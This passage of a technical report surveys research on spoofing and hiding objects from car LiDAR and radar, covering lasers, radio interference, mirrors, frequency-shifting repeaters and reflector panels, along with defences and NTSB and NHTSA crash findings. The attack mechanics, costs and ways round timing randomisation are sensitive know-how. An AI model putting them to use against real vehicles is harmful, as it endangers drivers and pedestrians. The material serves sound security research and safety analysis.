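Sato, Suzuki and colleagues also attacked a small vehicle that was driven by Autoware and again used a VLP-32c LiDAR. The vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car when there was no attack, but drove into the car under the removal attack. In a separate test, the vehicle stopped in front of a spoofed wall and stayed there for as long as the attack continued.

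These tests examined how a laser on the road affected a vehicle's braking, which earlier work had done only in simulators. But the vehicle moved slowly, at up to 5 kilometres per hour in the removal test, to avoid damage, and 15 in the creation test. Autoware did not use a neural network to detect objects. None of the experiments combined a fast car, a neural detector and software in control of the brakes.

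The high-speed results make a similar crash plausible, since hiding the pedestrian did not become harder as the car went faster. They don't show how a complete commercial system would respond to a LiDAR that suddenly returned noise in one direction. It might slow down or rely on its cameras and radar, though Autoware did neither in this configuration.

### Radio waves, mirrors and rain

*PhantomLiDAR* (2024) produces false points with electromagnetic interference instead of a laser. A LiDAR's receiver amplifies very small electrical signals from its light detectors, and its wiring can act as an antenna. A strong radio signal can therefore add a voltage that the circuits register as light. The signal does not have to enter through the sensor's window, so an optical filter cannot block it, but metal shielding can weaken it.

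An attacker can spoof LiDAR with a mirror and no electronics, an attack that Yahia and colleagues studied in 2025. Suppose a flat mirror stands 20 metres ahead and turns the beam towards a hedge 10 metres to the side. The echo returns by the same route, 30 metres each way, so the LiDAR records the hedge as a point 30 metres straight ahead. If the mirror points at the sky instead, no echo returns, and both the mirror and whatever is behind it disappear from the scan. Random timing and fingerprinting cannot detect this, because the light is the LiDAR's own. However, the mirror has to be large and well placed, and a given angle works only for part of a car's approach.

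Rain weakens a real echo more than an attacker's pulse because the echo travels through it both out and back. In rain that reduces visibility to one kilometre, a pulse from 40 metres away keeps about 86% of its strength and an echo keeps 73%, so the attacker gains little. The gain is much larger in dense fog. With visibility of 50 metres, the pulse keeps over 20 times as large a share of its strength as the echo does. These estimates ignore water on the sensor's cover, which scatters both kinds of light and may make an attack less precise. Bad weather can also make a removal attack easier by leaving fewer real points to remove.

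Attackers can also target a vehicle's estimate of its own position, rather than the objects it detects. Many vehicles make this estimate by matching LiDAR scans, and *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) shifts it with false points.

### What an attacker would need on a public road

All the laser attacks need a clear line of sight to the LiDAR. The high-speed system is designed for a straight, flat road and a LiDAR at a known height, because it aims only from side to side. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues consider vertical aiming a minor engineering problem and note that fast roads are mostly flat. According to their conference slides, the attack device cost about $2,300, plus about $10,000 for general laboratory equipment. An organised group could afford that, but building and calibrating the system takes considerable expertise.

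Eye safety constrains LiDAR manufacturers more than attackers, because manufacturers must keep every product within the exposure limit for human eyes. This is why fingerprints are short. A criminal could ignore the limit, at the risk of injuring bystanders or the people in the car. Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues calculated that their outdoor beam stayed within the limit, and people near the laser in the 60-kilometre-per-hour tests wore protective goggles.

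The choice of LiDARs leaves a larger gap in the evidence. The models tested all use pulses at wavelengths between 860 and 905 nanometres, so the results don't cover LiDARs that work at 1,550 nanometres or those that send a continuous beam of changing frequency, as car radar does. A simple false pulse would be unlikely to work on the continuous-beam type. The team injected only 28 false points into the Ouster OS1-32, but mainly because it had no laser diode that matched the sensor's wavelength, so the low count is weak evidence that the sensor resists spoofing.

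Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues could not test Waymo's LiDARs, which the company designs itself and does not sell. Waymo's vehicles carry four LiDARs, and the 60-kilometre-per-hour spoofing system tracks one at a time. The researchers argue that an attacker could use several devices, and that blinding one LiDAR may be enough because a car's LiDARs mostly cover separate areas to avoid interfering with one another. They didn't test either claim. Before publishing, they informed five LiDAR suppliers and eight companies that develop automated driving, and one car manufacturer asked for more time to investigate the effect on its vehicles.

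## How radar is spoofed

Most car radars determine distance from an echo's frequency, whereas a pulsed LiDAR uses the echo's arrival time. An attacker can therefore falsify a radar's distance reading either by delaying a signal or by shifting its frequency.

### From a beat frequency to distance and speed

A car radar's chirp, or sweep, climbs in frequency at a steady rate S, called the slope. The receiver mixes the echo with the outgoing sweep to produce a beat signal at the difference between their frequencies. The range R follows from this beat frequency, f_b:

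R = c·f_b/(2S)

Suppose S is 30 megahertz per microsecond. The echo from a car 50 metres ahead arrives after a third of a microsecond, when the sweep has climbed 10 megahertz, so the beat frequency is 10 megahertz. If an attacker raises the frequency of the returning signal by 1 megahertz, the beat frequency falls to 9 megahertz and the radar places the car at 45 metres. If the attacker lowers the returning signal by 1 megahertz instead, the beat frequency rises to 11 megahertz and the radar places the car at 55 metres.

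A sweep is too short for an object's movement to change its distance noticeably. To measure speed, the radar compares the phase of the beat signal, its position within a cycle, from one sweep to the next:

v = λ·Δφ/(4π·T)

Here λ is the wavelength, Δφ the change in phase and T the time between sweeps. At 77 gigahertz the wavelength is 3.9 millimetres. If sweeps start every 20 microseconds, a car approaching at 10 metres per second moves 0.2 millimetres between them. The round trip shortens by 0.4 millimetres, about a tenth of a wavelength, and the phase changes by 37 degrees.

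Software arranges the echoes in a grid of distance and speed. It records a detection wherever the echo in a cell is much stronger than those in the cells around it, then groups neighbouring detections into objects. Some newer systems instead pass a map of the echoes to a neural network.

### Creating, hiding and moving objects

A creation attack sends the radar a copy of its own sweep with a false delay or frequency, and changes the phase from sweep to sweep to imitate movement. The phantom object's distance and speed have to be consistent. If it gets 10 metres closer every second but its measured speed isn't 10 metres per second, software could reject it.

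Komissarov (2021), in *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar*, created a phantom car that appeared to make an emergency stop. However, 15-metre cables connected the attacking device to the radar, as Vennam, Jain and colleagues (2023) point out in *mmSpoof*. *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (2022) reports a wireless attack on automotive radars at 76 to 78 gigahertz, the band that current cars use. The attack created several moving phantoms at chosen angles and used noise to hide real objects.

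The device in *mmSpoof* receives the radar's signal, shifts its frequency, amplifies it and sends it back, so it doesn't have to predict when the radar will transmit. The frequency shift changes both the distance and the speed that the radar measures, but a small change in the shift makes the speed reading wrap around while barely changing the distance. The attacker can therefore set distance and speed almost independently, with distance in steps of about 30 centimetres.

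Vennam and colleagues mounted a commercial 24-gigahertz radar on a moving car and placed the spoofing device on a tripod. They tried to add 30 metres to the measured distance and 2 metres per second to the measured speed. The median errors were 1.8% and 2.7%, respectively. The paper reports these results as "success rates" of 98.2% and 97.3%, but those figures measure the accuracy of the false readings, not the share of attempts that worked. The device cannot change the direction of its signal, so a phantom object always appears in line with the attacker.

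A removal attack can exploit the comparison between neighbouring cells by surrounding a real echo with clutter. The echo no longer stands out, so the software discards it. *MadRadar* (Hunt, Angell and colleagues, 2023) combined this method with phantoms, hiding a real object and creating a false one elsewhere so that the object appeared to have moved. The system did not need to know the radar's settings in advance, because it learned them by listening to six frames, or sets of sweeps.

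Most of the precise results come from simulation, because the physical prototype worked at a much lower frequency than a car radar. The table compares a simulated long-range car radar with the prototype. The simulated errors cover only successful attacks, which made up over 90% of the attacked frames.

| | Simulated car radar | Physical prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 77 GHz | 1.5 GHz |
| Smallest resolvable gap in distance | 0.21 m | 6.1 m |
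| Distance error, 90% of cases within | 1.28 m | 9.67 m |
| Speed error, 90% of cases within | 0.04 m/s | 1.80 m/s |

Outdoors, the prototype hid a car driving away from a stationary radar. The car was about 50 metres away when the attack began, and the radar immediately stopped detecting it. In another test, the attackers drove away from a slower car carrying the radar, but the radar showed them approaching.

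Nearby objects are harder to hide because their echoes are stronger. Doubling the distance to an object reduces its echo to a sixteenth of its strength, while doubling the distance to an attacker reduces the attacker's direct signal only to a quarter. In simulations with the attacker 75 metres away, the removal attack became much less effective on objects closer than about 25 metres. Under the dry-road assumptions used earlier, a car that first detects an obstacle at 25 metres can stop in time from 50 kilometres per hour but not from 60.

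Neither team connected the radar to a car's brakes or tested a neural detector. *TileMask* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2023) tested one, RODNet, by adding a false signal to radar recordings of a parked car. RODNet missed the car in only 15% of frames. The paper explains that the network recognises the pattern of echoes from different parts of a vehicle, which a single false echo does not change. The test used an older spoofing method, so it does not show how RODNet would perform against *MadRadar*.

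### Passive reflectors

The attack in *TileMask* changes that pattern without transmitting anything. Zhu and colleagues attached two panels of angled metal tiles to the back of a parked car. The tiles weakened or strengthened the echoes from selected spots. The panels covered 0.06 square metres in total, about the area of an A4 sheet, and the team disguised them as a pizza advertisement.

The researchers drove a radar-equipped car towards the parked car, from 20 metres away to 2 metres, 40 times without the panels and 40 times with them. RODNet detected the parked car in 95% of frames without the panels and 7% with them. With the panels on, it never detected the car beyond 8 metres. A car that first detects an obstacle at 8 metres can stop in time only if it is travelling below about 28 kilometres per hour. Similar panels in a backpack reduced how often a pedestrian was detected from 89%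 of frames to 5%.

The shape of the panels mattered more than the metal, since two flat metal boards at random angles hid the car in only 7% of frames. The team designed the panels with full knowledge of RODNet, but the panels also hid the car from three other networks in 50% to 72% of frames. They also worked on a different saloon car, but hid an SUV in only 38% of simulated frames.

In *MetaWave*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) used tags that absorb radar waves, reflect them or change their polarisation (the direction in which the waves oscillate). They tested a 24-gigahertz radar in 20 places and report success rates of 97% for falsifying distance, 96% for angle and 91% for speed. The success criteria were lenient for a driving system. An attack on speed counted as a success if the reading was wrong by more than 0.19 metres per second (about 0.7 kilometres per hour). The distance error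 averaged 1.3 metres, which might hardly affect braking, but the angle error was more serious, averaging 38 degrees. The objects were usually only 4 metres from the radar.

Two surveys, *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) and *A Survey on Reconfigurable Intelligent Surfaces Towards Practical Deployments* (2025), still draw on these 2023 experiments. The second cautions that passive tags often depend on careful placement and on knowledge of the scene and the radar's settings. *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* extends passive reflection to objects that affect radar, camera and LiDAR together.

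### Defences in the sweep

A radar can vary the timing of its sweeps so that an attacker cannot predict them. A timing error of one microsecond moves a transmitted phantom by 150 metres. When Hunt and colleagues randomised the start of each frame by up to about 3 microseconds, their phantoms no longer appeared at the intended distances. Their attack system then detected the randomisation and spread clutter over about 1,000 metres of distance, which still hid the real car. As with LiDAR, random timing protected better against adding false objects than against hiding real ones.

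Randomizing the radar's timing doesn't stop the attack in *mmSpoof*, because the spoofing device returns whatever signal the radar sends. Pausing the radar to listen for other transmitters doesn't expose the device either, because it has no signal to return during the pause.

Changing the slope is more effective. A 1-megahertz shift moves an object by 5 metres at a slope of 30 megahertz per microsecond, but by 7.5 metres at 20 and by 10 metres at 15. If the slope changes with every sweep, the phantom has no consistent distance. Vennam and colleagues say this would defeat their attack, but expect it to make the radar's processing much more complex. The radar measures speed by comparing phase across many matching sweeps, and *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (2025) warns that varying the waveform may weaken this comparison. Hunt and colleagues wrote in 2023 that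 no commercial millimetre-wave radar supported randomising slope and timing.

Varying the sweep would probably do little against the panels in *TileMask*, since they alter real echoes whatever their timing or slope.

### Interference between cars

Other cars' radars can cause similar errors by accident. If another radar's sweep has the same slope and arrives at the right moment, it can create a ghost object. A sweep with a very different slope briefly crosses the receiver's frequency range and adds a burst of noise, which can hide a weak echo such as a pedestrian's.

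Accidental ghosts rarely last. A typical receiver filters out beat frequencies above about 15 megahertz, so in the example with a slope of 30 megahertz per microsecond, the other radar's sweep creates a ghost only if it arrives within about half a microsecond of the receiving radar's own. If the two radars' clocks differ by ten parts per million, the sweeps drift apart by 10 microseconds every second, and the ghost disappears after about a twentieth of a second. An attacker corrects for this drift to keep a phantom in place.

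Many radars detect and delete short bursts of noise in the beat signal. This helps against accidental interference, but the removal attack in *MadRadar* produces a beat signal that looks like an ordinary echo, so the filter misses it.

Radars can also avoid interfering with one another by changing frequency. *Analysis of Proactive Uncoordinated Techniques to Mitigate Interference in FMCW Automotive Radars* (2026) examines radars that start each sweep at a random frequency. This works only if the sweep leaves part of the band free, but finer distance resolution requires a wider sweep. A 150-megahertz sweep can separate objects 1 metre apart, and six such sweeps fit side by side in the 1-gigahertz band for long-range radar. Separating objects 10 centimetres apart takes a 1.5-gigahertz sweep, and only two of those fit in the 4-gigahertz band for shorter ranges.

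The paper also considers basing each radar's frequency on the car's compass direction, so that cars heading toward each other use different parts of the band. This reduces the number of likely interferers but leaves each radar a smaller part of the band for random frequency changes.

### Why radar systems ignore stationary objects

Radar can also miss a stopped vehicle without any attack or interference, because the software discards its echo. From a moving car, everything fixed to the ground appears to approach, so the software subtracts the car's own speed to identify stationary objects. Most of these are harmless, such as signs, bridges, crash barriers and manhole covers.

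A conventional car radar has trouble telling a stopped vehicle from other stationary objects, such as overhead signs. At 100 metres, its coarse angle measurements can misplace an object by the width of a lane. A sign 5 metres above the radar is only three degrees above the horizontal at that distance, and many radars do not measure height at all. If a car braked for every stationary echo that might be in its lane, it would often brake unnecessarily.

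Many driver-assistance systems therefore ignore radar echoes from stationary objects, or give them little weight, unless the object was moving earlier or a camera also detects it. A car approaching a stopped lorry on a motorway may not brake, even if its radar receives a strong echo and measures the distance accurately.

Because of this filter, a simple radar system might ignore the parked car in the *TileMask* tests even without the panels, which would make them unnecessary. Komissarov's phantom would be more likely to pass the filter because it appears to move before it stops.

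### Fog, glare and angular detail

Radar keeps working in fog, darkness and glare. Tesla nevertheless removed radar from its cars.

Radar's main weakness is its coarse angular resolution, which in radians is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna array. At 77 gigahertz, an array 8 centimetres wide resolves about 2.8 degrees, or 2.4 metres at 50 metres. A pedestrian beside a parked car at that distance can merge with it into one echo, unless the pedestrian is moving and the radar can separate the two by speed.

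Newer imaging radars combine many transmitting and receiving antennas to imitate a larger array. Khan and colleagues note that 4D radars also measure elevation, which helps software distinguish a bridge from a lorry below it and reduces the need to discard stationary echoes. Vennam and colleagues expect that an imaging radar with suitable software could recognise that a phantom lacks a vehicle's shape, although the attack might still make the radar's perception less reliable. One-degree resolution would require an array about 22 centimetres wide, and at 50 metres the radar still could not separate objects less than about 0.9 metres apart by angle alone.

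## What crash investigations found about sensors and perception

Two US agencies have published much of the detailed evidence on how perception fails in real crashes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected accidents, determines a "probable cause" for each and recommends changes. It does not assign blame and cannot order a recall. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order recalls, but it looks for defects, which are only some of the causes of crashes. A system can miss an obstacle without being defective if its maker never designed it to detect that kind of obstacle.

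### Williston: a trailer across the road

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling at 119 kilometres per hour on a highway near Williston, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system controlling the steering and speed. A lorry coming the other way turned left across its path. Neither the driver nor the car braked, and the car went under the trailer, which tore off the roof and killed the driver.

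The weather does not explain the crash. The NTSB found a clear sky, a dry road and the sun high behind the car, and a witness reported no trouble with glare. The two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds. Under the dry-road assumptions used earlier, a car travelling at 119 kilometres per hour needs about 95 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 2.9 seconds at that speed.

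The car's emergency braking required its camera and radar to agree. NHTSA (2017) reports that the camera's software classified vehicles using a large dataset of images of vehicles from behind, and did not count the side of a trailer as a valid target. The radar software looked for vehicles moving in the same direction as the car. A trailer crossing at right angles can look to such a radar like one of the stationary objects that many systems ignore.

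Autopilot's cruise control could also brake for an object that the camera detected but could not classify, again only if the radar detected it too. The car's log contains no sign that the system registered the lorry at all.

Soon after the Williston crash, Tesla said that neither the driver nor Autopilot had detected the trailer's white side against a bright sky, which would make low contrast the cause. Investigators could not check this, because the images they recovered from the car came from an unrelated earlier event. But the system's design limits could explain the failure even if the image was perfect. In track tests shortly after the crash, a similar Tesla and a Mercedes avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively to a realistic dummy vehicle crossing ahead. None of the dozen manufacturers NHTSA surveyed said it had designed its systems up to model year 2016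 to brake for crossing traffic. The camera's software had been trained on the backs of vehicles, not the sides, so Williston looks more like a distribution shift than a sensor failure.

NHTSA closed its investigation without identifying a defect, but said this did not mean that none existed. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the lorry driver's failure to yield, combined with the Tesla driver's inattention and overreliance on automation. It also criticised Autopilot's design for letting him disengage from driving for so long. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip and detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds in that time. According to Tesla's manual, the steering function was for roads with entry and exit ramps, but the software let him use it on this highway, which had ordinary junctions.

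The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes a similar crash three years later, in March 2019, when a Tesla Model 3 and an articulated lorry collided at a junction in Delray Beach, Florida, killing one person.

### Tempe: a pedestrian whose label kept changing

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The vehicle, a modified Volvo SUV, had one LiDAR, eight radars and eleven cameras. Its sensors registered her with plenty of time to react, and its driving system reported no sensor faults during the trip.

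The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software recorded.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Vehicle's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (from LiDAR) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
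| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
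| 0.02 | – | – | Operator takes the wheel |

The SUV was travelling at about 71 kilometres per hour, almost 110 metres from Herzberg, when its radar first detected her. The SUV needed about 39 metres to stop, so it could have avoided hitting her by braking as late as roughly 2 seconds before impact. The software therefore had more than 3 seconds to determine that she was crossing the road.

Two design choices kept the software from correctly predicting Herzberg's path. First, whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions to predict its path. A single position gives no speed, so the software treated Herzberg as stationary after most of the changes. Second, when a label lasted long enough for a new track to form, the software predicted her path partly from how objects with that label usually move, and vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane usually travel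 along it. The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross the road outside a crosswalk, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

Darkness had little effect on this sequence, because the log lists radar or LiDAR as the source of every label, and neither needs daylight. The pedestrian becomes visible in the forward camera video only about 2 seconds before impact, but NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same hour could see much better than the video suggests.

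The emergency response also failed. Uber's software defined an emergency as any situation that required braking at more than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking force faster than a set limit. It then suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and calculated another path. It gave no alert when this second began. If a collision was still unavoidable after the second ended, the software slowed the car gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to reduce the force of a crash.

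Without the one-second delay, the SUV could have started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, when it was about 22 metres from Herzberg. If the brakes had immediately reached 7 metres per second squared, the SUV would have hit her at about 30 kilometres per hour instead of 63. But Uber's software limited how quickly braking could build up to 5 metres per second cubed, so it would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. Removing the delay alone would therefore have reduced the impact speed much less.

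Volvo's emergency braking was off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies were concerned that the two systems' radars, which used the same frequencies, would interfere, and that the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its system switched on. The SUV avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 kilometres per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it shows the most that Volvo's system could have achieved.

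According to the NTSB, the probable cause was that the operator failed to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. She looked down 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The agency also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, including its weak risk assessment and operator oversight, and listed Herzberg's crossing while impaired and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as further factors. Uber later changed its software to keep an object's track when the object's label changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking cannot prevent a crash.

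### San Francisco: a misjudged collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then began to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 6 metres. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise's recall filing, which covered 950 vehicles, states that the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Moving out of traffic is a reasonable response to a minor side impact but dangerous when someone is under the car. The recall changed how the software responds after such a collision.

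The engineering firm Exponent, which examined the crash for Cruise, found that one of the taxi's side cameras had the woman's feet and lower legs in view from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. A LiDAR on the roof cannot detect a person beneath the car, so the software has to keep a record of where the person was before the impact. If someone disappears from view immediately after a collision, it is safest to assume they are under the vehicle.

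No human supervisor was on board to correct the error. The pull-over manoeuvre was meant to bring the taxi to a minimal risk condition, but it relied on the same incorrect assessment of the collision.

### Philadelphia: a stationary car at motorway speed

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two 2024 crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driver-assistance system. Both cars were Mustang Mach-Es with a forward camera and five radars, and both hit stationary cars at night. The record of the Philadelphia crash is more useful.

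At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling at 116 km/h on Interstate 95, through roadworks with a speed limit of 72 km/h. A Toyota had broken down in the left lane, and a Hyundai had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Hyundai without braking and pushed it into the Toyota, killing the drivers of both stopped cars.

The BlueCruise module stored readings for the last 2 seconds before impact. In the first two readings, the combined camera and radar data showed a moving vehicle 71 metres ahead and nearly 5 metres to the right. This was probably a car that had just swerved around the stopped vehicles. For the next second or so, the module recorded no vehicle ahead. At 0.4 seconds before impact, it recorded a stationary vehicle 15 metres away, with a confidence of 0 on a scale from 0 to 5. Emergency braking required a confidence of 5. The module requested a collision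 warning only in the last 0.2 seconds.

The camera system never detected a threat, so the NTSB concluded that the late detection most likely came from the radar. Yet an image the camera stored 1 second before impact shows the Hyundai about 30 metres ahead, and the system had reported no blockage. The camera had received enough light to record the car, which suggests a detection failure rather than a complete loss of signal. Darkness may still have contributed. The Hyundai stood between two street lamps, investigators could not establish whether its rear lights were on, and Ford's manual warns that the system has limited ability to detect unlit vehicles at night.

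Under the earlier assumptions, the Ford needed about 90 metres to stop, so it would have had to start reacting 2.8 seconds before impact. The stored readings begin only 2 seconds before impact. They show that the system failed just before the crash, but not what it detected when it could still have prevented it. The swerving car may also have blocked the sensors' view, and the NTSB could not determine when that car had changed lanes.

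Ford told investigators that it did not expect current camera and radar systems to identify a stationary car confidently enough to brake at high speed in the dark. The NTSB agreed that both crashes were probably beyond the system's capabilities. Safety organisations had tested the Mach-E's braking with good results, but only at speeds up to 80 kilometres per hour when the car ahead was stopped. The NTSB concluded that at the speed limit of 72 kilometres per hour, the system would have been more likely to warn the driver earlier or make the crash less severe.

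A second camera, which faced the driver, also produced a misleading result. It recorded with high confidence that she was attentive and looking at the road for the last 5 seconds, but a still image from it shows her holding an object that resembles a phone in front of her. The system could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at something in the same direction. The NTSB estimated that her blood alcohol level was about twice the legal limit.

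The NTSB cited sensing as a factor in only one of the two BlueCruise crashes. In San Antonio, where a Mach-E hit a stationary Honda the week before the Philadelphia crash, it listed the system's inability to detect and respond to the car as a contributing factor. In Philadelphia, it cited the driver's impairment and distraction, her speed, and the way Ford had integrated its speed control with BlueCruise. It did not list sensing there, although only the Philadelphia crash had direct evidence of late detection.

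A US rule issued in 2024 will require most new cars, from September 2029, to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 100 kilometres per hour, including at night, and to at least begin braking at speeds up to 145. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 119 kilometres per hour would hit the obstacle at about 63 if it started braking at the distance needed to stop from 100. According to a study the agency cites, the lower impact speed would cut the chance of a serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%.

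### Where each system failed

| Crash | Evidence that a signal existed | Failure in the software | Human supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | No images of the crash survived | Detection: the system was not built to recognise a crossing trailer | Driver inattentive |
| Tempe, 2018 | Radar and LiDAR registered the pedestrian for 5.6 seconds | Classification, tracking and emergency planning | Operator looking at her phone |
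| San Francisco, 2023 | A side camera had the pedestrian's legs in view | Classification of the collision, tracking and planning | Nobody on board |
| Philadelphia, 2024 | A stored image shows the stopped car | Detection by the camera, then low confidence in the combined data | Driver impaired and probably using a phone |

In each of the three later crashes, at least one sensor had recorded something useful before the software made its final mistake. Better sensors could have helped in Philadelphia by making the stopped car easier to detect. In Tempe, the vehicle already had all three main types of sensor, and another one would not have stopped the software from discarding the pedestrian's track.

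### The cost of false alarms

The companies had designed their systems to avoid braking in response to false alarms. Uber told the NTSB that it suppressed braking for a second because false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres. Ford gave the same reason for designing its cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 105 kilometres per hour. NHTSA noted that Tesla and its competitors had designed their classification software to avoid false braking.

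Braking for a false object can cause a rear-end collision. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's vehicles had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of those another vehicle hit the test vehicle from behind. These totals do not show whether any of the test vehicles had braked for a false object.

Unexpected braking also led NHTSA to open an inquiry into Tesla in February 2022. Over nine months, the agency had received 354 complaints from owners whose cars had braked suddenly at motorway speeds with driver assistance on. The inquiry eventually covered about 695,000 vehicles, and NHTSA closed it on 2 July 2026. Closing an investigation does not prove that a system has no defect, as the agency made clear in its Williston notice.

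A driver's complaint can establish that a car braked without an obvious reason, but not why. The camera may have registered a shadow as an obstacle, the software may have predicted that a real car in the next lane would cut in, or the map may have contained a wrong speed limit. These causes could feel much the same to the driver, and only the car's internal data can separate them. Of the three, only mistaking a shadow for an obstacle is a creation error of the kind that attackers try to produce by spoofing.

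### Waymo's recalls over closed lanes

Having several types of sensor does not prevent every failure. Waymo's vehicles carry cameras, LiDAR and radar, yet the company issued recalls in 2026 over closed freeway lanes. The November recall covered 4,488 vehicles.

Lane closures are harder for a self-driving car to interpret than to detect. Cones and barriers are solid objects that LiDAR can measure well, but a car can detect every cone and still drive between two of them if its software doesn't recognise that the row closes the lane. It may also rely on a map that shows the lane as open. A recall over driving into closed lanes is therefore evidence that the driving system as a whole failed, but doesn't by itself show that a sensor missed anything. For the same reason, it is weak evidence about whether a car with only cameras would have done better or worse.

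### Whether spoofing has caused a crash

No official finding attributes the Williston, Tempe, San Francisco, San Antonio or Philadelphia crash to deliberate spoofing. How strongly this counts against spoofing depends on how much data each vehicle kept. For the Tempe crash, Uber gave the NTSB a comprehensive set of sensor data and video. The radar, LiDAR and cameras all registered a real person in the road, so a false signal is an unlikely explanation.

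An attack is harder to rule out from the Philadelphia data. The module kept only six images of 160 by 120 pixels and readings for one vehicle ahead, and it did not keep the raw radar signal. A removal attack on the radar would have left a record of "no vehicle", just as a missed detection would, so a record like this one might not reveal a crash caused by spoofing. Nothing suggests that an attack took place, and the ordinary difficulty of detecting a stationary car explains the crash well.

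### What crash reports leave out

The Ford's BlueCruise module stored no data about the San Antonio crash, possibly because the impact cut off its power, so investigators could not find out whether the camera or the radar had detected the Honda, or with what confidence. US law sets standards for the recorders that store a car's speed and braking before a crash, but it does not require manufacturers to record what driver-assistance sensors detect. After the Williston crash, the NTSB had to rely on Tesla and its proprietary software to retrieve and interpret the car's data.

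NHTSA may never learn of many crashes. Since 2021, it has required companies to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. These are crashes that involved a death, a trip to hospital, a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, an airbag deployment or a vehicle that had to be towed. But a company can report only the crashes it learns about. Ford found out about the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an internet forum, and about the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. Ford's routine data transmissions did not include whether an airbag had deployed.

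Ford submitted 35 such reports between July 2021 and December 2025. Sixteen came from drivers or their representatives, and the source of another 11 is unknown. Only two list the car's data transmissions as the source, and Ford had in fact learned of one of those crashes from the driver. A manufacturer whose cars report every airbag deployment automatically would file more reports even if its cars crashed no more often. The NTSB found such differences in reporting between manufacturers and concluded that NHTSA's data are probably incomplete.

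Companies can also leave out important facts. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA on the San Francisco crash did not mention that its taxi had dragged the pedestrian, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep parts of a report confidential, including the description of the crash. The public entry may then show that a crash happened without indicating what the sensors detected.

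Even complete reports would not give a crash rate, because they do not include how far all the vehicles drove with the system on. A company that reports ten times as many crashes as another may simply have ten times as many cars in use. Researchers can instead compare similar cars with and without the system. The NTSB cites a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US insurers, that did this for Nissan and BMW models. It did not find a lower crash rate for cars with Level 2 systems than for cars with only crash-avoidance features such as emergency braking. The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, so the result may not hold for newer systems.

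## Camera-only driving in glare, fog and dust: the Tesla investigation

In October 2024, NHTSA opened investigation PE24031 into crashes in poor visibility that involved Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's camera-only driver-assistance feature. The opening notice, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One killed a pedestrian, and another reportedly caused an injury. The investigation covered about 2.4 million Teslas.

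On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002. The notice opening this second phase lists 3,203,754 vehicles, nine incidents and, as before, one death. The agency is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

An engineering analysis involves deeper technical testing and comparisons with other manufacturers. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, NHTSA typically completes one within 18 months, which would mean by September 2027. It often comes before a recall but, as Teslarati points out, does not guarantee one.

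### The alleged defect

In 2024, NHTSA described the problem broadly as a failure of FSD's controls to react appropriately to reduced visibility. By 2026, it had narrowed its focus to degradation detection, the software that checks whether the cameras' view is still clear enough to rely on. The alleged defect is that, in reduced visibility, this software fails to detect that the cameras are impaired and to warn the driver appropriately. FSD could therefore miss a car in a dust cloud without having this defect, as long as it detected the impairment and warned the driver in time.

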